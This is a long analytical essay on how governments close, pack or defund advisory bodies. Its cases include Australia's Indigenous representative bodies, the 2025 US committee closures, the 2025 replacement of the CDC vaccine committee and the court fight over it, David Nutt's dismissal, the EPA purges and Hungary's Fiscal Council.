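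The next government, under Gough Whitlam, created the National Aboriginal Consultative Committee in 1973. More than 27,000 Indigenous people voted for its 41 members. No act of parliament established it, and the Department of Aboriginal Affairs ran it as one of its programmes. The committee wanted executive power as well as the right to advise, and it fought with ministers over the slow progress of land rights.

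A 1976 review faulted the government for holding elections without saying clearly what the committee was for, and the members for being unwilling to be merely consulted. It also found that the committee and the department had been hostile to each other from the beginning. The review recommended replacing the committee with a statutory body that had more members and more money. The minister abolished the committee in May 1977 without needing Parliament's approval, and its replacement was also a departmental programme.

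That replacement, the National Aboriginal Conference, had 35 elected members and lasted until 1985. From 1979 it campaigned for a treaty between Indigenous people and the Australian government, and took the campaign to the United Nations. Its proposals included reserved seats in Parliament, self-government for Aboriginal communities, and reparations of 5% of national product for 195 years. In 1983, a Senate committee examining the treaty idea recommended making the conference an independent statutory body with better funding. This was the second such recommendation in seven years, and the government again did not follow it.

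The treaty campaign does not fully explain why ministers closed the conference. Nugget Coombs, a senior public servant who had long supported land rights, reported in 1984 that the conference had lost touch with local communities and that its voting system weakened its claim to represent them. The Auditor-General found many accounting failures, most of which he attributed to inexperience, and a few cases of self-serving and possibly fraudulent spending. But Coombs had recommended a reformed national body with stronger regional roots. The government announced in April 1985 that the conference would end in June and that a replacement would follow later, but Parliament did not create one until 1989. If the conference had been established by statute, ministers would at least have had to explain this gap to Parliament before creating it.

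#### ATSIC

Parliament set up the replacement, the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Commission (ATSIC), by statute. Indigenous voters elected its leadership, and it took over the work of the Department of Aboriginal Affairs, including large employment and housing programmes. This gave its members the executive role that the 1973 committee had wanted.

The government set the programmes that took up more than 85% of ATSIC's budget, and ATSIC's staff were public servants who answered to the minister. Another department controlled most Indigenous health spending. Tom Calma, the social justice commissioner, wrote in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Building a sustainable National Indigenous Representative Body* (2008) that perhaps ATSIC's greatest problem was that people blamed it for a lack of progress on Indigenous disadvantage, although it delivered few of the services that could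 have reduced it. He wanted any successor to leave service delivery to government. An elected body with a large budget and little control over it will probably find it harder to criticise policy than a body that only advises, because the elected body has to defend the results of the spending.

John Howard, who had opposed ATSIC's creation, became prime minister in 1996. His government cut ATSIC's discretionary funding and ordered reviews and a special audit, which found no fraud. In 2003 it moved ATSIC's service delivery to a separate agency. A review that year recommended reuniting the two bodies and giving the regions more say.

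By then ATSIC had lasted seven years under Howard's coalition government, which disliked it but had no majority in the Senate. The Labor opposition changed its position after the media aired criminal and fraud allegations against two of ATSIC's leaders, and in 2004 its leader, Mark Latham, announced that Labor would abolish ATSIC. The government then announced its own abolition plan, and the repeal passed with Labor's votes. The regional councils stayed on as advisers until June 2005.

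A statute therefore protects a body only as long as no majority in the legislature is willing to repeal it. ATSIC had depended on the support of one large party, and the Climate Change Authority depended for a time on a very small one. Anyone assessing a statutory body's safety should count the legislators who would vote to keep it now, since the majority that created it may no longer exist. Public reputation matters more under a statute than it first appears, because it affects whether defending the body would hurt an opposition party politically. The repeal of ATSIC's statute left out the Torres Strait's regional authority, which had separated from ATSIC in the 1990s and still operates.

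#### A company and a constitutional proposal

The next body was set up to avoid dependence on Parliament. The National Congress of Australia's First Peoples, founded in 2009, was a company whose members were Indigenous individuals and organisations. Its designers chose this form so that no government could dissolve it. They also asked for a permanent endowment so that it would have its own money, but Labor governments under pressure to cut spending refused and funded the Congress through the annual budget instead.

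After the Coalition won in 2013, Abbott appointed his own Indigenous advisory council. A government commission set up to find savings then criticised the Congress for duplicating existing advisory bodies, apparently meaning the new council. The 2014 budget ended the Congress's funding. It survived for five years on subscriptions and volunteers, and in 2016 it brought Indigenous organisations together to publish joint demands before the election. It went into administration in June 2019 and closed in July after the minister declined to rescue it. Abbott's council also lapsed, without being formally abolished. It seems to have last met in February 2019, and by 2020 all its seats were vacant.

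The company form worked exactly as its designers intended, and the government never did dissolve the Congress. The weakness was the missing endowment.

In 2017 a convention of Indigenous delegates at Uluru proposed a national Voice written into the constitution, the strongest legal basis available. Changing the Australian constitution requires a majority of voters nationally and a majority in at least four of the six states. In October 2023 about 60% of voters rejected the Voice, and it lost in every state. The federal government did not legislate for a weaker version afterwards.

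The Voice would have had less protection than its place in the constitution suggests, because a constitution can guarantee that a body exists much more easily than it can guarantee that the body is useful. The amendment said that there would be a Voice and that it could make representations to Parliament and the government, but it left Parliament to decide the Voice's composition, functions, powers and procedures. A hostile majority could not have abolished the Voice but could have reduced it to a handful of members with a small office, which is roughly what happened to the Climate Change Authority. Supporters had good reasons to leave the details to Parliament, since putting them in the constitution would have meant holding a referendum even to change a quorum.

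Two states have legislated for First Nations representative bodies. South Australia passed an act for an elected First Nations Voice in March 2023, before the national vote, and held the first elections in March 2024. In late 2025, Victoria's parliament passed a treaty act that gave the state's First Peoples' Assembly, first elected in 2019, a stronger legal basis by making it part of a permanent statutory body, Gellung Warl. The Victorian opposition voted against the act and promised to repeal it. Both bodies rest on ordinary legislation, so their future depends on state elections, as ATSIC's depended on federal politics.

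Of the four national bodies that operated, ATSIC, the only statutory one, lasted longest, at about fifteen years. The two departmental programmes lasted about four and eight years, and the Congress about ten, half of them without government funding. This fits the view that a statutory basis helps a body last, but four cases are too few to establish it. ATSIC also ran large programmes, which made it harder to close regardless of its legal basis.

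### American committees in 2025

The United States has far more cases. In February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to disband "unnecessary" advisory committees and named several himself. In the fiscal year that ended that September, the government closed about 160 committees, or about 15% of the total, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*. Six of those closures came in the last months of the Biden administration. Since 1997 the government had closed an average of 39 committees a year and created an average of 47, whereas the Trump administration created six.

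The Department of Health and Human Services closed the most committees. It closed 77 in 2025, more than a quarter of its total, after closing two in the 2024 fiscal year, according to *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, a *Nature* analysis that Scientific American republished in April 2026. The National Science Foundation closed 14 of its 52, and NASA lost 6 of its 11. The Department of Energy replaced six with a single committee covering all its science. Total counts vary with the definition of a science committee, but all are far outside the normal range. The *Nature* analysis found more than 100 closures at science agencies, while the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counted 150, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*.

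The government said that the committees were redundant, wasteful or ineffective. A White House spokesman argued that a glut of them had done little to inform policy during the covid pandemic. Some were certainly dispensable. Carrie Wolinetz, who used to run several such panels at the National Institutes of Health and criticised the closures, agreed that committees can outlive their purpose and that agencies should review them regularly. In a few cases the objection was ideological. Project 2025, a plan for Trump's second term from the conservative Heritage Foundation, had attacked a Treasury committee on racial equity and a Census Bureau committee on racial and ethnic populations, and the administration closed both.

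Waste is a poor explanation for many of the other closures. Almost a third went against the advice of the agencies that ran the committees. The State Department said it could not replicate the work of its 58-year-old council on American schools overseas, but lost the council in March. The Transportation Department wanted to keep a panel on the dangers of lithium batteries in aircraft, but lost it in April. The Agriculture Department first told a member of its fruit and vegetable committee that it was closing every committee the law did not require, and later that it was short of money. The committee had cost $81,000 the previous year, mostly for travel, and the member said they were willing to meet online.

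These closures did the government very little political harm. Bloomberg Law found that most happened with little or no public explanation, and sometimes the members weren't told much either. A committee on long covid, which included doctors and a patient with the condition, received an email ending it "effective immediately" before it had ever met.

Committees with a basis in statute had stronger formal protection. Congress had created more than 580 of the roughly 1,000 committees, and agencies could not close many of these on their own authority. If all 160 closures came from the other 420 or so, the government shut more than a third of the committees it was free to shut. The true share is probably somewhat lower, since some of the closed committees may have had some statutory basis. Trump had made the same distinction in his first term, when he ordered agencies to end about a third of the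 committees that the law did not require.

In September 2025 Trump renewed nearly two dozen panels that presidents had created directly, although they were among the committees he could have ended most easily. A weak legal basis makes closure possible but doesn't make it likely. A body's usefulness to whoever can close it may protect it better than its charter does, but that does little to protect a body that intends to be critical.

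Some statutory bodies survived only in name. Congress had required the NIH to have a board that reviewed the agency's organisation. The NIH did not convene it in 2025, while the agency cancelled thousands of projects and centralised the review of grant applications, the kind of changes the board exists to discuss. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of its committees on the day of Trump's inauguration, and about a dozen of those committees still had no members months later. In April 2026 the White House dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which by law oversees the National Science Foundation. The White House said that a 2021 Supreme Court decision raised constitutional questions about members whom the Senate had not confirmed, and that it wanted Congress to update the law.

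The administration did not need the kind of repeal that Australia's government had failed to get. It could leave the statutes in force and not hold the meetings, so long as Congress did not object. A statute thus depends on legislators both to refuse to repeal it and to insist that the government carry it out. The second is harder to get, because a majority party can let its own president ignore a law without voting on the matter.

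Courts can sometimes make the government follow the law on advisory committees. In 2025 the energy secretary privately picked five researchers who disputed mainstream climate science to write a report, outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Two advocacy groups sued, and in January 2026 a court ruled in their favour. But that case concerned a committee the government had set up improperly, and an outside group would have a harder time persuading a judge to order an agency to convene a committee it would rather ignore.

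The same Act will make the closed committees slower to rebuild. Glen Staszewski, a professor of administrative law, told Bloomberg Law that its requirements for new committees would be an obstacle for any later president who wanted to restore them. The NIH closed more than two dozen boards that reviewed grant applications and gave much of their work to ad hoc panels, which do not have to meet the Act's rules on balance and openness. An empty statutory board is easier to restore, because a new government only has to appoint its members and call a meeting.

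## Appointing and removing members

A government that can revive an empty board by appointing members can capture a working one in much the same way. Most of the rules meant to prevent this cover nomination notices and term lengths, and governments have found ways around nearly all of them.

### Choosing the members

A minister or president makes the final choice of members for most advisory bodies, so the more useful constraint is usually on the list they choose from. Congress set such a constraint for the pesticide panel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA's head must pick the panel's seven members from twelve people, six nominated by the National Institutes of Health and six by the National Science Foundation. The president appoints the heads of both, so a determined president could control the list as well, but would need the help of two more organisations.

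An open call for nominations is weaker, because the minister can ignore everyone who applies. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines since 1964, used to combine an open call with screening by officials. A court ruling on the committee, Murphy (2026), *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, describes the procedure. Officials emailed professional organisations, academic centres, and past and present members. Applicants submitted a CV, letters of recommendation and ethics forms, which a steering committee reviewed. The process took about two years, after which the health secretary selected the members. It was based on regulations and the agency's own documents, and no statute required it in that form.

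A law or charter can also require members to have particular expertise. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA's seven-member committee on air quality to include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency. ACIP's requirement was only in its charter. According to CDC's *Amendment to the Charter of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, members had to be authorities on immunisation and public health, or have expertise in using, researching or assessing vaccines. A requirement must be specific to be enforceable, although the details can go out of date.

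Rules on conflicts of interest either exclude people with financial ties or let them serve but bar them from particular votes. Exclusion is simpler, but in a small field the people who know most about a product have often worked for its maker or its regulator. ACIP used the second method, which relies on members disclosing their interests fully. Under its charter, an official could let the six non-voting government members vote if conflicts or absences left too few members able to vote.

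Short renewable terms give members a reason to please whoever will decide on their reappointment. A single long term removes that reason but may leave the body with a poor member for years. ACIP's charter set terms of "up to four years", so a secretary could appoint members for much less.

Many founders of advisory bodies set no rules for removing members. In the United States, the power to appoint someone normally includes the power to dismiss them unless a law provides otherwise. Australian statutes more often list the permitted grounds for dismissal, such as misbehaviour, incapacity or bankruptcy. That may be why Australian ministers left seats on the Climate Change Authority empty when members resigned, rather than dismissing those who stayed.

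### How long a majority lasts

Fixed, staggered terms protect a body by making a new government wait to appoint a majority of its members. If N members serve terms of T years that end at even intervals, N/T seats fall vacant each year, so a government needs m × T / N years to appoint a majority of m members.

ACIP had 17 members in June 2025, so nine made a majority. With four-year terms, a little over four seats would open each year, and a government would need about 2.1 years (9 × 4 / 17) to fill nine.

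| Rule for a 17-member body | Time a new government needs to choose nine members |
|---|---|
| Three-year staggered terms | 1.6 years |
| Four-year staggered terms | 2.1 years |
| Six-year staggered terms | 3.2 years |
| Eight-year staggered terms | 4.2 years |
| Removal at will | As little as one day |

A new government always has to wait slightly more than half a member's term before it has appointed most of the body. The old majority would outlast a four-year government only if members' terms were longer than about seven and a half years. Few advisory bodies have terms that long, and a reasonable argument against them is that a government could leave office without having chosen most of its advisers.

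The calculation works only if terms end at even intervals, and ACIP's did not. When the health department announced the removals, it said that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, and that without removals the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028. The complaint was fair, because a government that fills most of a committee in its last year gets much more than its share of influence over the next government's advice. A founder can prevent this by fixing in law how many terms end each year.

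The calculation also assumes a fixed number of seats. A minister who can enlarge a committee of 17 could add 18 allies and have a majority the same day. ACIP's charter capped the committee at 19 members, but the secretary approves the charter and so could approve a higher cap.

Above all, it assumes that members can stay until their terms end. Trump appointed Roger Severino to a three-year term on the council of the Administrative Conference of the United States. In 2021 the Biden White House asked Severino to resign, and Biden dismissed him when he refused. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected his challenge in 2023, holding that a fixed term limits how long a member may serve but does not by itself stop a president from ending the appointment sooner. The years in the table therefore apply only where the law also restricts removal, which ACIP's charter did not.

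### The removal of the vaccine committee

ACIP has more power than most advisory bodies. When the CDC's director adopts its recommendation for a vaccine, most private health insurers must cover that vaccine without charging the patient. The committee also draws up the list of vaccines that a federal programme buys for children whose families might not be able to afford them.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. At his confirmation hearing, he had promised senators not to change the committee, according to *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. On 9 June he removed all 17 members, and on 11 June he named eight replacements, so every member was then his choice.

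In the Wall Street Journal on the day of the removals, Kennedy argued that most members had received money from drug companies and that the committee had become a rubber stamp that never recommended against a vaccine. Concern about conflicts of interest is legitimate, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires protection against special interests. But the concern applied more to the committee of 25 years earlier than to the one he dismissed. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in JAMA in 2025 that the share of ACIP members declaring a conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Kennedy also made no findings about individual members, which he would have needed if his aim was to remove those with conflicts.

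Kennedy's supporters also object to the old members' outlook. Aaron Siri, a lawyer who worked for Kennedy's presidential campaign, wrote in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that the old members promoted vaccines with little regard for safety, and that the new panel was at least a move towards balance. A secretary can lawfully change the panel's outlook by appointing different people as terms end, though this takes longer.

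In three votes in 2025, the new panel recommended against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal, made covid vaccination an individual decision, and ended the general recommendation that newborns receive a hepatitis B vaccine. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11 without consulting the committee, so even members Kennedy had picked could not count on being asked.

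#### The March 2026 ruling

In July 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued over Kennedy's order cutting back covid vaccine advice. They later widened the case to cover the new panel and the January cuts. The Academy also began to publish its own vaccine schedule. On 16 March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal district judge in Massachusetts, ruled that the groups would probably succeed in showing that the new panel broke the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The ruling was preliminary and based on incomplete evidence, and the case continued.

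The Act requires balance in "the functions to be performed" as well as in points of view, and Murphy started with the functions. ACIP exists to advise on vaccines, and its charter required expertise in them. Murphy found that only six of the 15 members then serving had meaningful experience with vaccines, even on the most generous reading. Kennedy had appointed two of those six after the medical groups filed their motion, so Murphy assumed they were qualified. The other nine included a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon and an emergency physician. Murphy accepted that many were experts in their own fields, but thought that a committee of people from outside the relevant field could not represent the range of opinion within it.

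Murphy also examined how Kennedy had found the appointees. The department had published no call for nominations in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and had ignored its own year-round application process. Even if the search began on the day Kennedy took office, it lasted less than four months. Because the government did not explain why it had skipped the usual steps, Murphy found the appointments probably "arbitrary and capricious", the standard American courts use for official decisions made without a reasonable explanation.

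The finding about procedure seems more secure than the one about expertise. One member Murphy counted as unqualified was an epidemiologist who had studied tuberculosis and other infectious diseases for more than two decades, and another judge might well have accepted her. The government did little to help its appointees beyond citing the short biographies on the committee's website, and Siri, who supports them, complained that it had filed no evidence of their experience.

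Murphy suspended the appointments of 13 members and all the votes the new panel had taken, as well as the January cuts to the childhood schedule. He did not reinstate the 17 people Kennedy had removed.

#### Rewriting the charter

The court had assessed the members against a charter that the secretary could change, and the department changed it within weeks. Associated Press' *Updated rules for CDC vaccine advisory panel reflect Kennedy skepticism* (2026) reported in April that the new version broadened the qualifications for members, which could let in Kennedy's allies, and put more emphasis on possible harms from vaccines. A department spokesman said that renewing the charter was a routine requirement and did not signal a wider change of policy. Dorit Reiss, a law professor who studies vaccine policy, thought the wording suggested that the department had some of the suspended members in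 mind, according to HealthDay's *New rules may allow broader picks for CDC vaccine panel*.

The renewal then failed for an unrelated reason. The department had missed a public notice deadline under rules the government had amended in December 2025. The charter therefore lapsed, and the CDC had to re-establish the committee, which it announced in May in the Federal Register (2026).

The charter that the department posted in June requires the members as a group to cover a balanced mix of science, medicine and public health, but does not require any individual member to know about vaccines. The department also dropped the commitment to hold about three meetings a year and added four little-known groups with a record of anti-vaccine statements to the non-voting organisations that advise the committee. It said that the changes clarified the committee's role and improved transparency. Jake Scott,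 an infectious disease physician at Stanford, told CIDRAP that the department was changing the rules to suit the people who had failed to meet them.

The same appointments may still fail in court under the new wording. The Act, which the secretary cannot amend, requires fair balance, and the committee's main function is still to advise on vaccines. But the charter no longer requires each member to have the relevant expertise, so a judge will have to rely more on the Act's general requirement of balance. Murphy had also judged the panel against its written plan for balanced membership, and the government had removed the rule that committees must have one. A founder who wants courts to enforce an expertise requirement should put it in the statute.

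#### The appeal and the cost of the remedy

The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 members. For the time being, it accepted the suspension of their votes and of the cuts to the childhood schedule. At the hearing on 6 October 2026, its lawyer, Matthew Zorn, argued that the committee could not meet because Kennedy feared that a court would block any new appointments too, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. The chief judge, David Barron, was sceptical about the remedy, saying that Murphy had not explained the legal basis for blocking the appointees and that it was hard to tell what harm this was meant to address. The medical groups' lawyer replied that blocking them protected public health. The appeals court had not ruled by early December.

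ACIP has not met since December 2025. The CDC had cancelled three meetings by mid-November and scheduled the next for 24–26 February 2027, according to Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, a newsletter sympathetic to Kennedy. If that meeting goes ahead, the gap will have lasted about 14 months.

This can cost patients money, because insurers' duty to cover a new vaccine depends on ACIP's recommendation. In August 2026 regulators approved a new flu vaccine from Moderna for people aged 50 and over. A 63-year-old man with asthma had to pay $40 for it, and said his insurer had told him it was not covered because ACIP had not recommended it. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* explains that the duty normally starts with a later insurance year. A recommendation in December 2026 could bind insurers from January 2028,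 but one made a month later might not bind them until January 2029, though insurers can choose to pay earlier.

The court is only partly responsible for the gap. Murphy rejected the medical groups' request to ban the committee from meeting because he did not want to assume that the department could not appoint a lawful one. He also rejected the government's suggestion that he suspend only as many members as balance required, because that would have meant choosing the committee by veto. Kennedy could therefore appoint new members by the normal procedure from March. The department did not call for nominations until 30 October, and it set a deadline of 31 December. Its notice did not say whether it meant to replace the whole panel, according to Demasi, in *Kennedy moves to rebuild ACIP*. Siri pointed out that the government had never asked for the order to be paused during the appeal, and the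 medical groups accused it of stalling the appeal for months, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*.

A panel of recognised vaccine experts chosen through an open process would be very hard to challenge under Murphy's reasoning, though Zorn's worry about another lawsuit is reasonable. The order preserved the existing childhood schedule, but it could not make a reluctant secretary appoint a committee to give new advice. A secretary who doubts the value of vaccines loses less from the delay than most of his predecessors would have.

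Kennedy has also reshaped the Preventive Services Task Force, which decides the preventive care that insurers must cover. Roy (2026) reported in *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health committee* that Kennedy named eight members in September, a year after the task force last met.

### David Nutt and the freedom to disagree in public

Removing one member can make an advisory body less independent if the other members understand why. David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, chaired Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a statutory body that ministers must consult before changing a drug's legal classification. In 2008 the council advised the government to leave cannabis in class C, the lowest category, but ministers moved it to class B. In a lecture at King's College London in 2009, Nutt criticised that decision and argued that alcohol and tobacco did more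 harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. A research centre at the college published the lecture in October, and the home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed Nutt as chair within days.

Johnson argued that Nutt could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy, and that he was confusing the public about where scientific advice ended and policy began. The argument has some merit, because a minister needs to be able to talk frankly with an adviser, which is difficult if the adviser may attack the decision the following week. But Nutt had given an academic lecture on his own subject, and most of what he said about harm was already in his published research. Johnson would also probably not have dismissed an adviser for campaigning in favour of government policy.

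Nutt could not rely on the council's statute, which protected the council's existence and its right to be consulted but did not limit the grounds for dismissing its members. Several members resigned in protest, and scientists pressed the government for written rules. The government published its *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government* in March 2010, and the Ministerial Code has required ministers to take account of them since that May. The principles give advisers academic freedom, protection from political interference, and the right to speak to the press and public independently of government, provided they make clear in what capacity they are speaking.

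These principles would have strengthened Nutt's case, but they might not have saved his job. They also forbid ministers and advisers to undermine mutual trust, and a home secretary could have accused Nutt of doing so. No independent person settles such disputes, and a dismissed adviser cannot legally enforce the principles.

In 2011 Parliament also removed a rule that had reserved places on the drugs council for people with experience in six fields, including medicine, pharmacy and chemistry. The government argued that this would let it choose a more suitable range of members. The change also gave ministers more control over appointments. The next public dispute came in 2019, when a minister refused to appoint Niamh Eastwood, who runs a drugs charity, after officials found social media posts in which she criticised government policy. A selection panel had judged her suitable. The 2010 principles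 mainly protect people who are already advisers, and she had not yet been appointed. Her rejection fits the Norwegian evidence that politicians exert most of their control before a commission starts work.

### Three purges at the environment agency

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, the head of the EPA under Trump, barred anyone who held an agency research grant from sitting on its advisory committees. He said that members of three of its main science committees had received about $77 million in such grants over three years, and that people who depended on the agency's money could not advise it independently.

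In 2017, EPA administrator Scott Pruitt barred people who held the agency's grants from serving on its advisory committees. Depending on a convener's money does threaten independence, because a scientist who hopes to renew a grant may hesitate to annoy the agency that awards it. But Pruitt applied the principle selectively. His rule exempted state, tribal and local government bodies that received EPA grants, and it did not cover people who worked for the industries the agency regulates. It mostly removed university scientists, who had to choose between their research money and their seat.

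Three federal courts ruled against the agency in early 2020. A trial court in New York found that it had not given a reasoned explanation for the policy. The appeals court in Washington agreed, noting that the agency had not explained why it abandoned its earlier conclusion that grant holders could serve without harming the integrity of its advice. The appeals court in Boston decided that judges could hear claims that a committee lacked fair balance, which a lower court had doubted. Murphy relied on that decision six years later in the vaccine case.

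The agency dropped the rule in June 2020, more than two and a half years after introducing it. By then it had filled the vacant seats, and the rulings did not remove the appointees. In 2019, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the appointment papers for two of the agency's most important panels lacked the usual written reasons from staff for preferring particular candidates.

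In March 2021, Michael Regan, who led the Environmental Protection Agency under Biden, dismissed all the members of its Science Advisory Board and its committee on air quality, more than 40 people in total. He said he was restoring scientific integrity after a flawed selection process, and invited the dismissed members to reapply. The agency called for nominations and appointed new panels over the following months.

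Two of the dismissed advisers, Stanley Young and Louis Anthony Cox, sued. They argued that the new panels were unbalanced because industry had too little representation and, repeating Pruitt's argument, that many of the new members received money from the agency. In early 2022, a federal judge refused to suspend the panels, and the lawsuit failed.

Regan had better grounds than Pruitt because there was documentary evidence that the selection had been irregular, and he replaced the members through an open process. But he also removed people without finding fault with their individual appointments, and he could have waited for their terms to end. In January 2025, within days of taking office, the new Trump administration dismissed all the members of the same two panels, and it could cite his example. A government that clears out a packed panel should expect its successor to do the same. It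 may do more for the panel's long-term independence by first getting the legislature to restrict removal.

### The National Science Board

Congress gave the National Science Board much stronger protection through staggered terms than ACIP had. Its 24 appointed members serve for six years, and eight terms end in May of every even-numbered year. A majority is 13, so a president needs two rounds of vacancies to appoint one. A president who took office in January 2025 would have had to wait until May 2028, more than three years.

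The White House avoided that wait by dismissing all 22 sitting members in April 2026. As with ACIP, the law set the length of members' terms but did not guarantee that they could serve them in full.

In *United States v. Arthrex*, the decision that the White House cited, the Supreme Court held that patent judges whom the Senate had not confirmed could not constitutionally make decisions that no more senior official could review. The board raises a real constitutional question too, because it sets policy for the National Science Foundation as well as giving advice, and its members have not needed Senate confirmation since a 2011 law.

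But it does not explain the dismissals very well. In the patent case, the Court left the judges in their posts and gave the head of the patent office the power to review their decisions. The problem also concerns how much power the posts carry, so if the White House was right, appointing new members under the same law would not solve it. Congress could have changed the law while the existing members stayed in their posts.

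### Telling renewal from packing

Governments are entitled to fill vacant seats on advisory bodies, and they naturally prefer people they find congenial. A government is packing a body when it chooses members for the conclusions they are likely to reach. Outsiders can rarely prove that motive, but they can check whether the government's stated reason for removing the old members also applies to the new ones.

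Kennedy's objection to financial ties would have led him to appoint vaccine experts without such ties, and it doesn't explain why he chose so many people with little experience of vaccines. Pruitt's objection to dependence on the agency should also have applied to state officials whose departments took its grants. Regan's appointments fit his objection better, since he objected to an irregular selection and then held a more regular one. A government that removes every member also needs a reason that applies to all of them, not just evidence against a few.

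Judges have trouble deciding whether a committee is balanced. In a 1989 case about a food safety committee, appeals court judge Laurence Silberman argued that courts had no workable standard for deciding which points of view a committee should balance. Retsef Levi, one of the suspended ACIP members, similarly said he did not understand how Judge Murphy thought himself qualified to assess the panel, according to tdefender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers as Lawsuit Challenging Previous Panel Members Drags On*. The outlet's parent group had tried to join the case. Robert Malone, another suspended member, objected in *The Administrative State vs. The People's Mandate* that a judge was obstructing a secretary with a democratic mandate.

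Malone's point has some merit, but Congress also had a mandate when it required balanced committees, and Murphy left the choice of new members to Kennedy. Levi and Silberman raise a harder problem, but courts can largely avoid it by asking narrower questions, such as whether members have the expertise the law requires, and whether officials followed their own published procedure and explained any departure from it. A judge can determine whether a department published a call for nominations without knowing anything about vaccines.

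A patient government can still pass these tests by advertising the posts, waiting a few months, writing a careful explanation and appointing qualified people who all agree with it. Courts would probably not intervene, and perhaps they should not. But the tests do force a government to choose qualified people in public view, which limits how far it can go.

They also do almost nothing for members who have already lost their seats, unless the law restricts removal. The simplest protection is a clause in the statute that allows dismissal only for stated causes, with written reasons. In the United States, such a clause might not survive a legal challenge if the body exercises executive power, because the Supreme Court has become hostile to limits on removal. The case for these limits is stronger where members only give advice.

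A founder can also plan for a court suspending new members. ACIP's charter already let members whose terms had expired stay for up to 180 days if no successor had taken office. If a statute had extended this rule to cases where a court suspends the successors, the old committee could have kept meeting during the lawsuit, and Kennedy would have had a strong reason to appoint a lawful replacement quickly.

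## Paying for the body and its staff

A committee that can lawfully keep meeting still needs money for its staff and office. Cutting that money is the quietest way to stop a body's work, mainly because an annual budget, unlike a statute, runs out unless the legislature renews it. A government without the votes to repeal a body's statute can instead leave the body's funding out of a budget bill that will pass anyway. The amount is usually tiny, so few legislators notice, and the government can call the cut a saving. The body keeps its statute and its name, as Australia's Climate Change Authority did after most of its staff had left.

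Threatening to cut an advisory body's funding can sometimes have the same effect as cutting it. *Independent Fiscal Institutions* (Kopits, 2011) reports that the governments of Canada and Sweden responded to criticism from their budget watchdogs by cutting the watchdogs' funding or threatening to. Kopits himself chaired a Hungarian watchdog that lost its funding and staff.

### What a founder has to decide

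An annual budget gives a government a chance to punish the body every year. A funding commitment of three to five years removes most of those chances and makes it easier to hire good people, who tend to want secure jobs. But it can leave the body short of money if its work grows, and a legislature can usually override its own commitment.

An advisory body's independence depends on the source of its money as well as the amount. Anyone can see a cut to a body that has its own line in the budget. But if the body is paid out of a department's budget, an administrator can reduce its funding without a vote by legislators, and outsiders may never find out who made the decision.

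Officials borrowed from a government department cost an advisory body less than a separate secretariat and know the department's files, but their promotion usually depends on the department. In Belgium, finance ministry staff draft reports for the High Council of Finance, which monitors public finances. Kopits credited these officials with proven impartiality, but thought the council looked the least independent of those he compared because the finance minister chairs it. A small body that cannot afford its own analysts would do better to borrow them from an agency outside the minister's control.

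Unpaid members have the advantage of no salary to lose, but they need another income, so unpaid posts tend to go to people who are retired, well off or on someone else's payroll. This works tolerably well for a scientific panel that meets three times a year, since universities pay most of the members. It works much worse for a chair who has to run an office, or for representatives of poor communities.

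### Hungary's Fiscal Council

Hungary ran a deficit of nearly 10% of GDP in 2006, the highest in the European Union, and needed a rescue loan in 2008. As part of the rescue programme, Parliament passed a law creating a three-member Fiscal Council to check whether budgets were realistic and estimate the cost of other bills. The council had strong formal independence. Members served single nine-year terms, Parliament could remove them only for cause, and public institutions had to supply data within two weeks of a request. In February 2009 Parliament elected Kopits and two colleagues unanimously, although the main opposition party, Fidesz, had not supported the law.

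The law did not protect the council's funding. In 2009 the council operated on 710 million forints from the state's general reserve. For 2010 it planned to spend 900 million forints (about US$4.4 million) and to have 47 posts, 44 of them in its secretariat, according to its budget plan (Költségvetési Tanács, 2009).

The council criticised governments of both parties. When the Socialist government proposed to stop regularly reporting the losses of state-owned companies, the council objected and the government withdrew its support. After winning a two-thirds majority in 2010, Fidesz revived and enacted the proposal. That November the council complained that the draft 2011 budget did not show in enough detail how the government had derived its main figures, the Hungarian news agency MTI reported in *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* (2010). The council also judged the medium-term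 projections grossly optimistic because they relied on an inflated estimate of how much a flat income tax would help the economy.

A Fidesz member of Parliament then proposed cutting the council's funding by about 99%, from 835 million forints to 10 million, according to WordDisk's online encyclopaedia entry *Fiscal council of Hungary*. The heads of the Swedish, British and Dutch fiscal institutions protested in the Financial Times, and more than 700 Hungarian academics and public figures signed a petition. In December, according to The Orange Files' *The Budget Council*, Parliament withdrew all the council's funding and dismissed its members, who had more than seven years left to serve. It also abolished the secretariat. The new council had an unpaid, part-time chair, and the heads of the central bank and the State Audit Office held the other two seats. Its only remaining task was to give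 a broad opinion on the budget bill.

The government was saving money, as it said, but the council's entire planned spending for 2010 was less than 0.2% of the 500 billion forints that the government said was missing from that year's budget.

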